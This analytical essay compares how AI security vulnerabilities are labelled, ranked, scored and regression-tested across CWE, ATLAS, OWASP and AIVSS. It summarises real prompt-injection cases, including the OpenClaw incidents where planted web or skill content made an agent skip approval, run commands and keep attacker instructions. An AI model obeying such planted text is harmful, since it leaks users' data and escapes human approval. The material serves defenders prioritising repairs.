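Faults in the surrounding system are easier to separate from the attacks that exploit them, because developers can inspect and repair that software directly. A recent vulnerability in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools shows how this distinction can be useful. One of the tools runs Python code for an agent after asking a person for consent. According to CIRCL's record, a crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through a second one, with a setting that skipped the consent request. Amazon labeled the vulnerability CWE-1427, but a tester could probably have found it without a prompt, by sending the same setting to the second tool directly. Missing authorization seems to describe the cause better, and Amazon fixed the vulnerability by releasing a new version of the tools rather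 than a new model.

Several of the model faults satisfy the first condition, more than one might expect from MITRE's note. An entry for safety training that affects only the first tokens would describe a definite property of a model, and testers could check for it without a list of jailbreaks. But they would need the version from before safety training, which companies with closed models rarely release. The original evidence also comes from Gemma and Llama-2, which are now old, so the entry might describe past training methods more than current ones.

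CWE-1039, which covers altered images and sounds, does not easily meet the first condition because its definition includes the attack. A carmaker looking for the weakness without assuming an attacker would need a different description, such as "small, irrelevant changes to an image alter the system's answer." Rain or dirt on a stop sign could then reveal the weakness, just as stickers could.

The test has two faults. CWE-1434, on insecure model settings, might fail the second condition because its main result is wrong answers, not attacks, yet a pharmacy would want to repair it. For such flaws, the condition should count the failures a repair prevents as well as the techniques it stops. The test also allows entries that are too broad to be useful. "The product uses a language model" would pass, because it is easy to check without naming an attack and removing the model would stop every technique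 in this section. David C accepts that remedy for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, but for a weakness entry, a repair should count only if the product can still do its job afterwards.

Some vulnerabilities involve both the model and the system around it. In November 2026 Amazon published a vulnerability in Kiro Web, its development tool, that let an attacker run commands in a subscriber's hosted environment. According to CIRCL, the agent repeated crafted content to the user, and Kiro Web failed to neutralize the markup in it. The attack worked with specific models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon classified the vulnerability under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the entry for operating system command injection.

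By the two conditions, the weakness is in Kiro Web. A tester could give it the same markup without any model, and repairing the way it handles markup would protect subscribers whichever model they chose. The list of models is still worth recording, because subscribers can use it to check whether they were exposed.

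## How real AI vulnerabilities are labelled

Amazon gave the Kiro Web vulnerability two weakness labels, but many AI records, such as GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, have only one. According to MITRE's CVE list, an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue, a page where a team discusses a bug or task. GitLab fixed the vulnerability in February 2025 and labeled it CWE-1427. It had reserved the CVE number in April 2024, seven months before MITRE published CWE-1427, so a record published that April would have needed a different label.

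CWE-1427 is the only catalog label in the record. The others in this table are the closest matches under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Label | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427 | GitLab built prompts in a way that let outside text pass as instructions | What leaked, and how it reached the attacker |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection, with Exfiltration as the goal | What the attacker did and why | What GitLab had to repair |
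| OWASP 2025 | Prompt Injection; Sensitive Information Disclosure | The attack and its effect | The fault, and the fact that both items describe one case |
| AVID | Security, Information Leak; Deployment | The effect and the life-cycle stage | The attack and the fault |

A full ATLAS description would probably need more labels. According to the security company HiddenLayer, MITRE maps each ATLAS case study to the various techniques seen in it. GitLab's public description is one sentence long, and the two reports it links to require permission to open, so an outsider can't be sure whether the attacker typed the instruction or planted it where someone else's assistant would read it. The severity rating suggests it was planted, because the attack is rated as needing another user to do something. If so, CWE-1427 may not be the right label under MITRE's mapping notes.

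The rating also lists a high impact on integrity, meaning an attacker could alter data. Neither the description nor any label in the table mentions this.

CVE records can also include a CAPEC label. GitLab left it out, but Salesforce used it in two records for the same product, Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder. Both records have the weakness label CWE-1427, but one has the attack pattern Code Injection and the other has Manipulating Writeable Configuration Files. Without those names, a reader could hardly tell the two vulnerabilities apart. Neither pattern is prompt injection, perhaps because CAPEC is no longer growing. The CVE format stores attack patterns in a field called "impacts", even though they describe techniques rather than effects.

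### One chain, four answers

MITRE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) describes a vulnerability in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. An attacker can use prompt injection to make a LangChain service fetch data from any address they choose, which is a form of attack called server-side request forgery. It depends on two faults: the model accepts an outsider's text as an instruction, and the software fetches whatever address the model supplies.

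Four sources each label this vulnerability differently. GCVE's *GHSA-6H8P-4HX9-W66C* (2023) copies GitHub's advisory, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) comes from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The last row comes from the prompt injection entry's list of examples, which CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) reproduces.

| Source | Weakness label |
|---|---|
| Official CVE record | "n/a" |
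| GitHub advisory | CWE-74 (injection) and CWE-918 (server-side request forgery) |
| INCIBE | CWE-74 |
| MITRE's example in CWE-1427 | CWE-1427 leading to CWE-918 |

GitHub and INCIBE could not have used CWE-1427 in 2023 because it did not exist yet, but the differences between the labels still matter to developers. A developer who sees only CWE-918 would restrict the addresses that the service can fetch, which is a well-understood repair. That would stop the request forgery, but an attacker might still be able to plant text that affects the application's later tasks, a risk the CVE record also mentions. If the developer sees only a prompt injection label, they might filter the prompts and leave the fetching code open to any prompt that gets past the filter. INCIBE's label doesn't clearly suggest either repair.

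GitHub's two labels are better than one, but they don't show whether the first fault leads to the second or the product has two unrelated problems. Only MITRE's example shows the order of the faults.

Sometimes the second label is more useful. In versions of the programming tool Eclipse Theia before 1.71.0, an attacker could put prompt templates in a code repository, and when someone opened it, the templates replaced the AI's instructions. CIRCL's copy of the record labels the flaw CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source. A developer can act on CWE-829 by refusing to load templates from repositories the user hasn't approved.

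### Labeling the outcome

The short record for EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, includes its outcome, attack method and cause (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", gives the outcome. The description gives the attack method, "Ai command injection". The weakness label gives the cause as CWE-74, the general entry for injection.

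Microsoft first labelled CVE-2025-32711 as CWE-77, command injection. It changed the label to CWE-74 on February 20, 2026, according to the change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CWE-74 is the parent of CWE-77, which is the parent of CWE-1427, the entry written for prompt injection, so the change moved the record one step further from that entry. The record gives no reason for the change. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified in August 2025, still has the old label, so people counting command injections could get different totals depending on which copy they use.

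Neither label covers the whole attack. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* says EchoLeak combined prompt injection with traditional security flaws, including a bypass of the content security policy, which limits where a web page can load material from. As with LangChain, a developer could fix the bypass without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

The title shows how analysts come to label the outcome instead of the cause. Someone who reads "information disclosure" and searches CWE for similar words will find CWE-200, "Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor". That label accurately describes what happened to Copilot's users, but it would fit a missing permission check, a successful SQL injection or the GitLab case just as well, and each of those needs a different repair. According to Inventive HQ's summary of MITRE's guidance, analysts should separate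 the weakness from what the attacker needs and from the technical impact. They should also record the labels they rejected, which would have helped anyone trying to understand Microsoft's change.

### How reliable are CWE labels?

MITRE reviews many labels each year for the CWE Top 25, its ranking of the most common and severe weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) began with 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. The team used automated scanning to select 9,468 of them (24 percent) for possible relabeling, either because their labels were too abstract or commonly misused, or because a keyword search of the description suggested a different label.

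Some of the selected labels were correct, so the 24 percent is not an error rate. MITRE admits that its keyword list is imperfect, and the scan could also have missed wrong labels, for instance when a misleading description matched a misleading label. MITRE asked the 281 CNAs that had published the records to check them. It received replies from 170 of them, covering 2,459 records, but it doesn't say how many labels they corrected and how many they confirmed.

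MITRE then reviewed some of the remaining records itself, including records from one CNA that had 1,884 in the selection. That CNA often chose a correct, specific entry but also added its broader parent. Each such vulnerability counted under two weaknesses, so MITRE removed the parent labels.

Counting rules can also change how common a weakness appears. MITRE used to convert every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, replacing specific ones with the nearest broader entry, but stopped doing this in 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives the example of CWE-269, on managing privileges, which had 219 records under the new rule but would have had 633 if MITRE had included records from its more specific entries. One of these entries, CWE-250, had 88 records and now covers excessive agency in AI agents.

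Labels seem to be getting better. MITRE marks some broad entries as "Discouraged" for labeling vulnerabilities, and their share of the labels in the Top 25 fell from 10.19 percent in 2024 to 5.42 percent in 2025. A new counting rule explains some of the fall, though MITRE says the share also fell under the old rule. The share of records with a label from the publishing CNA rose from 53 to 67 percent.

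These figures cover all software, and there are so few AI records that one mistake can distort the totals. The vuln.today page for MITRE's CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, lists 17 vulnerabilities. One, from November 2026, is in a Johnson Controls installer that an attacker can cause to load the wrong file. The description doesn't mention a language model. CWE-427 covers this kind of fault, so somebody probably typed an extra 1. If so, that error accounts for about 6 percent of the page's entries.

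### 135 weaknesses in ten weeks

Careful analysts can also find that the available entries don't suit their material. In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) labeled vulnerabilities in a new kind of AI application with CWE entries, but then decided not to use those entries as their classification.

The applications use "System One" models, which return a structured answer with a probability instead of free text. A program might ask whether a command is safe to run and receive "yes" with a probability of 0.93. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, on September 15, 2026. By November 26, Li and colleagues had found 523 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used Jev or one of its many successors. They searched GitHub's security advisories and the applications' issue pages for reported vulnerabilities. They kept only reports that showed a concrete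 weakness in model-related code that had been merged or released, which left 1,359 vulnerabilities. A search of the CVE list found no relevant records, so a study based on CVE data would include none of these vulnerabilities.

Most of the vulnerabilities had no CWE label, so the researchers assigned labels by hand. They followed MITRE's guidance, chose the most specific entry that fit, and left the label blank when the cause was unclear. They ended up with 135 different CWEs and four objections to using them as types:

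- Some entries were too coarse. CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", covered both an allowlist so broad that commands skipped the model's check and a program that accepted the model's verdict where a human had to approve.
- Related faults had different entries. Failing to check that an answer is of the right type is CWE-1287, while failing to check that the probabilities add up to one is CWE-1288. Both are failures to validate the model's response.
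- Some entries overlapped. CWE-313, on storing sensitive data unencrypted in a file, is a special case of CWE-312, on storing it unencrypted anywhere.
- Some reports did not contain enough information to choose a label.

The last objection would apply to any classification by cause. CWE's hierarchy partly resolves the second and third, because an analyst can count specific entries under a shared parent. But the parent of the two validation faults is CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", which covers so many other mistakes that an analyst would learn little about AI from the count. The first objection is the hardest to answer, because CWE has no more specific entry for a program that gives a model a human's authority.

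Li and colleagues instead sorted the vulnerabilities into 17 types by how the security control failed. They gave each vulnerability one main type and added CWE labels as notes. They separately identified 34 root causes, grouped by the stage of the application's work where the mistake occurs. In one home automation program, a user asks to lock the front door. The model chooses "turn off" because the program's description of that option includes locking. The program then translates "turn off" into "unlock" and opens the door. Li and colleagues file the cause of this case, and of 83 others, under decisions that the application omits or misapplies when it acts. A developer who reads that label knows to look at the code that carries out the model's answer.

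The 17 types also include outcomes. The two largest, Unintended Sensitive Data Transmission (202 vulnerabilities) and Private Application State Exposure (174), are named for what happens to the data. The list of root causes is more useful here, and its largest entry (154 cases) is failure to screen or remove sensitive material before sending it to the model.

Only 33 of the 1,359 vulnerabilities (2.4 percent) arose because the application treated untrusted content as instructions, intent or evidence. That fits Maugeri's finding that most AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software faults, but this sample, like the CVE list, is biased toward such faults. An injected instruction can also do less through a model that can only return a structured answer than through an agent that writes e-mails.

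### Following the links from one catalog to another

If MITRE's catalogs were fully linked, one good label would be enough, because an analyst could go from a CVE record to its weakness, then to the CAPEC patterns that exploit that weakness and the ATT&CK techniques related to those patterns. Hemberg, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses*, tested this by combining the catalogs into a single graph called BRON. In their 2020 data, 74 percent of ATT&CK techniques had no link to any attack pattern, and only 10 percent of attack patterns had links to both a technique and a weakness.

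They also tried to trace the ten vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often from 2016 to 2019. Only four led to an attacker's goal in ATT&CK. All four were linked through the same weakness to the same 50 attack patterns and five techniques, so a security team would have got the same advice for each.

Even a complete path from attack technique to vulnerability can be misleading. One example in the paper links an ATT&CK technique for discovering a system's network configuration to a CAPEC pattern for mapping networks, then to CWE-200, and finally to a vulnerability in Microsoft's graphics software. Each link is defensible, but the graphics vulnerability has no obvious connection with mapping a network. CWE-200 had links to nearly 60 attack patterns, more than any other weakness, and to over 6,600 vulnerabilities. When analysts label a vulnerability by its outcome, they connect it to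 almost every attack that could have the same outcome.

*Cybersecurity Defenses* (2024) could later connect only 685 of 295,604 CVE records to an ATT&CK technique, through 88 weaknesses. These records led to 100 techniques and sub-techniques, out of a total of 625 according to *From Attack Descriptions to Vulnerabilities* (Othman, Rimawi and colleagues, 2025). The two counts are not comparable with BRON's, because they appear to include only the vulnerabilities that MITRE cites as examples in CWE entries. Most CVE records have their own weakness labels, which would add many more connections.

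Othman and colleagues try to fill the gaps with software that compares the wording of attack descriptions and CVE records. With the best of 14 language models, the software found 94.7 percent of the known links, and 84 percent of the links it proposed were correct. They also confirmed 275 links missing from MITRE's catalogs. The software could save analysts a lot of time, but it would probably help less with identifying causes. It can easily match GitLab's record to a prompt injection technique because the record contains the words "prompt injection".

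Other projects rely less on the chain of links. *SMSI* (2026) uses it only to produce rough training data for a classifier, and tests the results against labels that experts assigned directly to 419 exploited vulnerabilities. *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, skips CAPEC. An analyst looks up the vulnerability's type, drawn from CWE, and finds up to three kinds of ATT&CK label, which keep the attack separate from its effects: the technique used to exploit the vulnerability, the primary impact and the secondary impact.

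MITRE does not appear to have published a mapping between ATLAS and CWE. ATLAS entries have no field for a weakness, and MITRE's D3FEND, a catalog of defensive techniques, lists no related attack or defense for CWE-1427. CAPEC can't easily provide the link, since its latest edition predates CWE-1427 by almost two years. Someone who wants an ATLAS label on GitLab's record therefore has to add it by hand, and the record's one-sentence description doesn't have enough detail to choose between direct and indirect prompt injection.

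## Which structure helps defenders decide what to fix first

A security team usually has more known faults than time to repair them. One simple way to prioritize is to group the faults by label and start with the largest group. A team that labels faults by attack technique may then start somewhere quite different from a team that labels the same faults by weakness.

### Ranking weaknesses by number and severity

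For the CWE Top 25, MITRE combines two figures for each weakness. Prevalence is the number of CVE records with that label. Severity is the average score of those records in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. MITRE rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

Score = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min) × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × 100

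Here n is the number of records for the weakness and s is their average CVSS score. The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values in the data.

Suppose the rarest weakness has 1 record, the most common has 1,001, and average severities range from 2 to 10. A weakness with 501 records and an average severity of 6 scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. A weakness with 101 records and an average severity of 9.2 scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. The less severe weakness ranks higher because it is about five times as common.

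MITRE intends the Top 25 not to highlight mistakes that developers rarely make. That makes sense for software in general but hides weaknesses in new kinds of product. MITRE reports that records for cross-site scripting rose by more than 3,000 in one year, so the most common weakness must have at least that many. With the 19 records in GCVE's list, CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, would score at most about 0.6 out of 100, even if all 19 had the highest possible severity.

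The Top 25 includes nine of the 17 weaknesses in CWE's AI view, but none of the four that are specific to AI. Its rankings come from records for all kinds of software, so they don't show which mistakes are common in AI products. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) covers the AI view's April release but doesn't mention a ranking for it.

MITRE also publishes a list based on vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which CISA has cataloged since 2021 as Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). MITRE applies the Top 25 formula to the 182 KEV records in the Top 25's data, fewer than one in 200 of the records there. The table compares the two rankings for the nine weaknesses from the AI view, using figures from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* and *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026).

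| Weakness | Rank in the Top 25 | Rank among exploited weaknesses | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 4 | Not in top 10 | 0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Upload of dangerous files (CWE-434) | 12 | Not in top 10 | 4 |
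| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | 22 | Not in top 10 | 0 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 23 | Not in top 10 | 2 |

A team that followed the Top 25 would start with cross-site scripting, while one that followed the exploited list would start with operating system command injection. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* suggests several reasons for such differences. Scanning tools find some weaknesses more easily, which raises their counts in the Top 25. Attackers prefer weaknesses that let them run their own code.

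Some exploitation is also hard to detect, so the zero beside missing authorization may mean that nobody noticed the attacks. MITRE notes that monitoring tools may not recognize an authorization exploit unless someone has configured them for the application. If an AI assistant uses its own account to e-mail a price list to an outsider, the message looks much like any other it sends.

The exploited list is also much less stable than the Top 25. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology*, the list stops at ten because the weakness in eleventh place had only four records, and from there down a single record can change the order.

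### Ranking techniques by how often they recur

In February 2026 MITRE tried a ranking of techniques on a single product. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. MITRE investigated four incidents that security researchers had reported within ten days:

- January 25: A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration file. By typing prompts into the chat window, the researcher also gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
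- January 26: Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on for the agent, and shared it on a public registry. It could run any code on the user's system. By exploiting flaws in a programming interface, they made the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- February 1: A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine. The link led to a page that sent the agent a forged request to change its configuration. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox. This vulnerability has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253.
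- February 3: Researchers at HiddenLayer put instructions in a web page that imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers. The model ran a tool without approval, and the resulting script added lasting instructions to its future prompts. An attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), MITRE broke each incident into ATLAS techniques and joined the steps into one graph of attack paths. The techniques that recurred were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar calls these "chokepoint techniques". If many attack paths run through the same technique, a defender who blocks it can stop all of them.

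But a common technique is a chokepoint only if attackers can't avoid using it. As MITRE describes it, the February 1 attack started with a forged web request, so a filter for malicious prompts might not have stopped it. All four cases also came from researchers, who tend to look for new and striking attacks, while criminals may prefer simpler ones.

MITRE's results show that identifying common attack techniques doesn't always identify what to fix. Changing the agent's configuration was among the most common techniques, but MITRE listed its mitigation as "Still Under Investigation". For each of five other techniques, MITRE recommended restricting the agent's use of tools when it handles untrusted data. A team could reasonably start with that mitigation, even though it isn't specific to any one technique.

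MITRE also listed the OpenClaw vulnerability behind each technique. Three techniques share the same vulnerability, which is that the agent carries out instructions it finds in search results, messages and skills. Other entries describe missing approval steps and a memory that stores web pages and user commands in the same way. These vulnerabilities are close to weaknesses, so MITRE's team evidently found it useful to record both techniques and weaknesses.

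### Twelve findings and two repairs

The two rankings can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company has an e-mail agent that can read messages, open attachments, send mail and delete files. Testers report 12 separate ways to make the agent do something it shouldn't.

| Weakness | Through e-mail text | Through attachments | Through role-play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls without authorization | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
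| Refusal training that gives way | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe display of the model's output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

When the team groups its findings by technique, e-mail text comes first with five, so the team considers filtering incoming messages. Grouping them by weakness puts unauthorized tool calls first with eight, so the team considers making the agent get permission before it uses a tool.

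The engineers estimate that the filter would take one week and stop three of the five e-mail findings. The authorization repair would take six weeks and stop all eight findings in its row.

| Repair | Weeks of work | Findings stopped | Findings stopped per week | Findings left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail filter | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Authorization repair | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 4 |

The filter is the better use of a single week, but the authorization repair leaves fewer than half as many findings open. If the team can do both, building the filter first leaves findings open for less total time. The team would have 12 open findings in the first week and nine in each of the next six, for a total of 66 finding-weeks, where one finding-week is one finding left open for a week. If it started with the authorization repair, it would have 12 open findings for six weeks and four in the seventh, for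 a total of 76. If all three findings that the filter stops are unauthorized tool calls, four findings remain open at the end in either order.

If attackers learn to get past the filter after only two weeks, the total for building it first rises to 78 and the advantage disappears. The filter has to work for about three weeks to justify delaying the repair, and the history of PHP-Nuke's denylist suggests that it might not.

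Ranking by technique works best when an attack is already under way, the team has only a few days, or the company bought the agent and can't change its code. Ranking by weakness works best when the team controls the code and has time for the longer job. It also helps when attackers can switch to another route. An attacker who switches from e-mail text to calendar invitations would avoid a filter on e-mail text but still run into an authorization check.

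The number of findings in each group isn't enough to decide what to fix first. E-mail text had five findings, but the filter could stop only three of them. The counts also depend on what the testers tried. If they had spent another day on role-play and found eight more cases, refusal training would have had the most findings, even though the agent hadn't changed. The team also has to consider severity, since a role-play finding may produce only an offensive joke, while an unauthorized tool call could delete a customer's files.

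### Scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to measure that severity for AI agents. It starts with an ordinary CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because an SQL injection does more damage in an agent that can read a database and email the results to a competitor than in a tool that only produces reports.

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, and it still appears to be the latest. It uses two equations:

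Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own instructions. T is 1 if attackers are known to be using the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has shown a working exploit, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 if the system's mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

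In one of the cases that OWASP scores, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running assistant a little at a time until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is small. The assistant's ten ratings add up to 6.5, someone has shown a working exploit, and there is no effective mitigation:

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

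AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

The score rises from the "Low" band to "High". OWASP concludes that in such cases a company should restrict the agent instead of focusing on the underlying technical fault. For example, if the assistant kept its memory for only one session, its memory rating would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the score would be 6.7, in the "Medium" band. A team can use the equation to compare possible changes to an agent, which it can't do with a count of findings.

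OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank vulnerabilities but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. The step from 5 to 6 may represent a larger or smaller increase in harm than the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores, and to treat scores within the same severity band as equal.

Under that rule, AIVSS gives little help with OWASP's own examples. Seven of its ten cases are "Critical" and the other three are "High", so a team would have seven cases tied for top priority. The original CVSS scores for the same cases span all four bands. The AIVSS equation contributes to this clustering because it raises each CVSS score part of the way to 10, so the lowest scores can rise the most.

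The warning also raises a question about the AIVSS equation. AIVSS adds the ratings and multiplies the result, but an assessor who rates an agent's autonomy 0.5 and its memory 1 doesn't know that autonomy contributes exactly half as much risk as memory. The same objection probably applies to the Top 25, since MITRE averages CVSS scores to calculate severity. OWASP says that the 0.67 value AIVSS uses for strong mitigations is provisional and needs checking against real deployments.

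The OWASP team is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for companies to use together with AIVSS. In SSVC, a company answers a series of questions and arrives at a decision instead of a number. That could help break the ties, because two "Critical" vulnerabilities may need different responses in a hospital and a games company.

### Starting from what needs protection

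Three researchers at Intel argue that defenders shouldn't start from a list of attacks at all. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose starting from assets, the parts of an AI system that an attacker might want to read, change or disable. They name eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
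- the criteria for testing or monitoring the model
- the results of that testing or monitoring
- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for the model and its training

They criticize ATLAS for how much work it creates. A team that starts from an ATLAS attack has to check, for every step, whether something in its product would let an attacker carry it out, and it has to go through the product again when a new attack appears. The team also needs to see inside every part of the system, but many companies use models and datasets made by others and can't inspect how they were produced.

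Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that the team analyze its product once, recording which asset each vulnerability affects and what an attacker could do to that asset. The method distinguishes nine such capabilities, four for reading an asset, four for changing it and one for making it unavailable. When someone publishes a new attack, the team checks whether any of the product's known vulnerabilities would give an attacker the capabilities the attack requires. For a model from another company, the team writes down its security assumptions.

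In the invented example, e-mail text and attachments are different techniques, but both let an outsider add to the agent's input. That input affects the agent's output, which includes its requests to use tools. A team that had mapped these connections would see that calendar invitations create the same problem, without waiting for a tester to try them. The map would also show where one authorization check could protect several routes.

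Supporters of threat-informed defense, who choose defenses by studying what attackers do, reasonably reply that an analysis of assets can identify more potential problems than a company can fix at once. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE argues that focusing on the most frequently observed techniques helps defenders find the vulnerabilities that attackers are most likely to use. MITRE also treats an attack's maturity as a rough guide to its likelihood, a guide that an asset map doesn't provide.

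Observed attacks are a weaker guide when a product is new, because few people have attacked it yet. Counting techniques can also mislead. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns that a company can have defenses for a high share of ATT&CK techniques and still have gaps in how well those defenses work.

The two approaches can be used together, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that existing frameworks complement theirs. A team could use assets to work out what an attacker might reach in its own product, and use reports of real attacks to decide which of those routes to close first. For AI systems, however, the reports are still too few and too uneven to show how likely each route is.

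### The counts that nobody has

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for language model applications, published in August, shows how much a ranking can depend on incomplete data. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment, but for this one OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

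Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's top ten because of the vote. Ranked by incidents alone, it would not have made the list. According to OWASP, companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it. A low count could mean good defenses, few attacks or poor detection. It could also result from the list's mixed labels, if analysts filed some prompt injections under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency.

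Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. The two rankings were much closer for Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says companies should start there, by limiting what an agent can reach if someone fools it. Zenity has a commercial interest in that advice, but both the vote and the incident data support it.

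Defenders lack figures on how common each weakness is in AI products. MITRE can count the CVE records labeled CWE-862, but to find out how many of those concern AI agents, somebody would have to identify the products and check the labels.

Defenders lack an exploitation rate for techniques, which is the share of exposed systems on which attackers have used a technique successfully. Thirty successful attacks would be alarming if 40 companies used the vulnerable agent, but much less so if 40,000 did. The maturity field in ATLAS shows whether attackers have used a technique, not how often, and OWASP lists incidents without counting the systems at risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps real attacks to ATT&CK techniques, but it covers attackers who used AI as a tool, not attacks on AI systems.

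Prevalence is probably easier to obtain than an exploitation rate. CNAs already supply most weakness labels, and they could mark which of their records concern products that use AI. An exploitation rate would require companies to report how many agents they run and how many attacks succeed. MITRE has a database where companies can share AI incidents, but incident reports alone leave out the agents that nobody attacked.

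## Which structure makes better regression tests

After a team fixes a vulnerability, a later change can bring it back. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which they rerun after each change. In the SQL injection example, the test would enter wiley's text into the search box and check that the database returns only wiley's items. Ordinary code like this gives the same answer every time, so one run per change is enough.

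A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, because products usually sample its words partly at random. A hidden instruction that fails in one test may work in the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

Retraining can also undo a repair. A developer who trains a model to write better code may change the parameters that made it refuse a harmful request. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are two configurations of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that this model resisted prompt injection better than any earlier Claude model on an external benchmark, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a product gives its model, improved those answers on Anthropic's own website. Anthropic found the same with an earlier model,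 Opus 5. A team therefore also has to rerun its tests after editing the system prompt.

Different tests can give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests. Both accounts can be right if the model got better at resisting some attacks and worse at resisting others.

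An old complaint about technique catalogs is that attacks can be reworded, and regression tests have the same problem. A test that repeats one hidden sentence can pass even though the same sentence still works in French.

### Turning techniques into tests

A technique entry is easy to turn into a test because it already describes what to try. NVIDIA's garak, the scanner behind many of AVID's reports, does this on a large scale. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the scanner has more than 190 probes and can test anything from a bare model to a complete application. A generator connects garak to the system being tested. A probe then sends its prompts, a detector checks each response for the failure the probe targets, and an evaluator scores the results. Testers can add "buffs", which paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts before the probe sends them.

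One probe, for example, hides an instruction in a résumé, and another hides one in text to be translated. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* describes both as string-based, so the detector presumably only searches the response for certain words.

Each probe has tags from schemes such as the OWASP list, AVID, CWE and the EU's AI Act. A tester can run only the probes that have OWASP's prompt injection tag, or group the results by AVID's effect categories. But even a probe with a CWE tag tests a system only against the particular prompts it sends, so a pass doesn't rule out the weakness.

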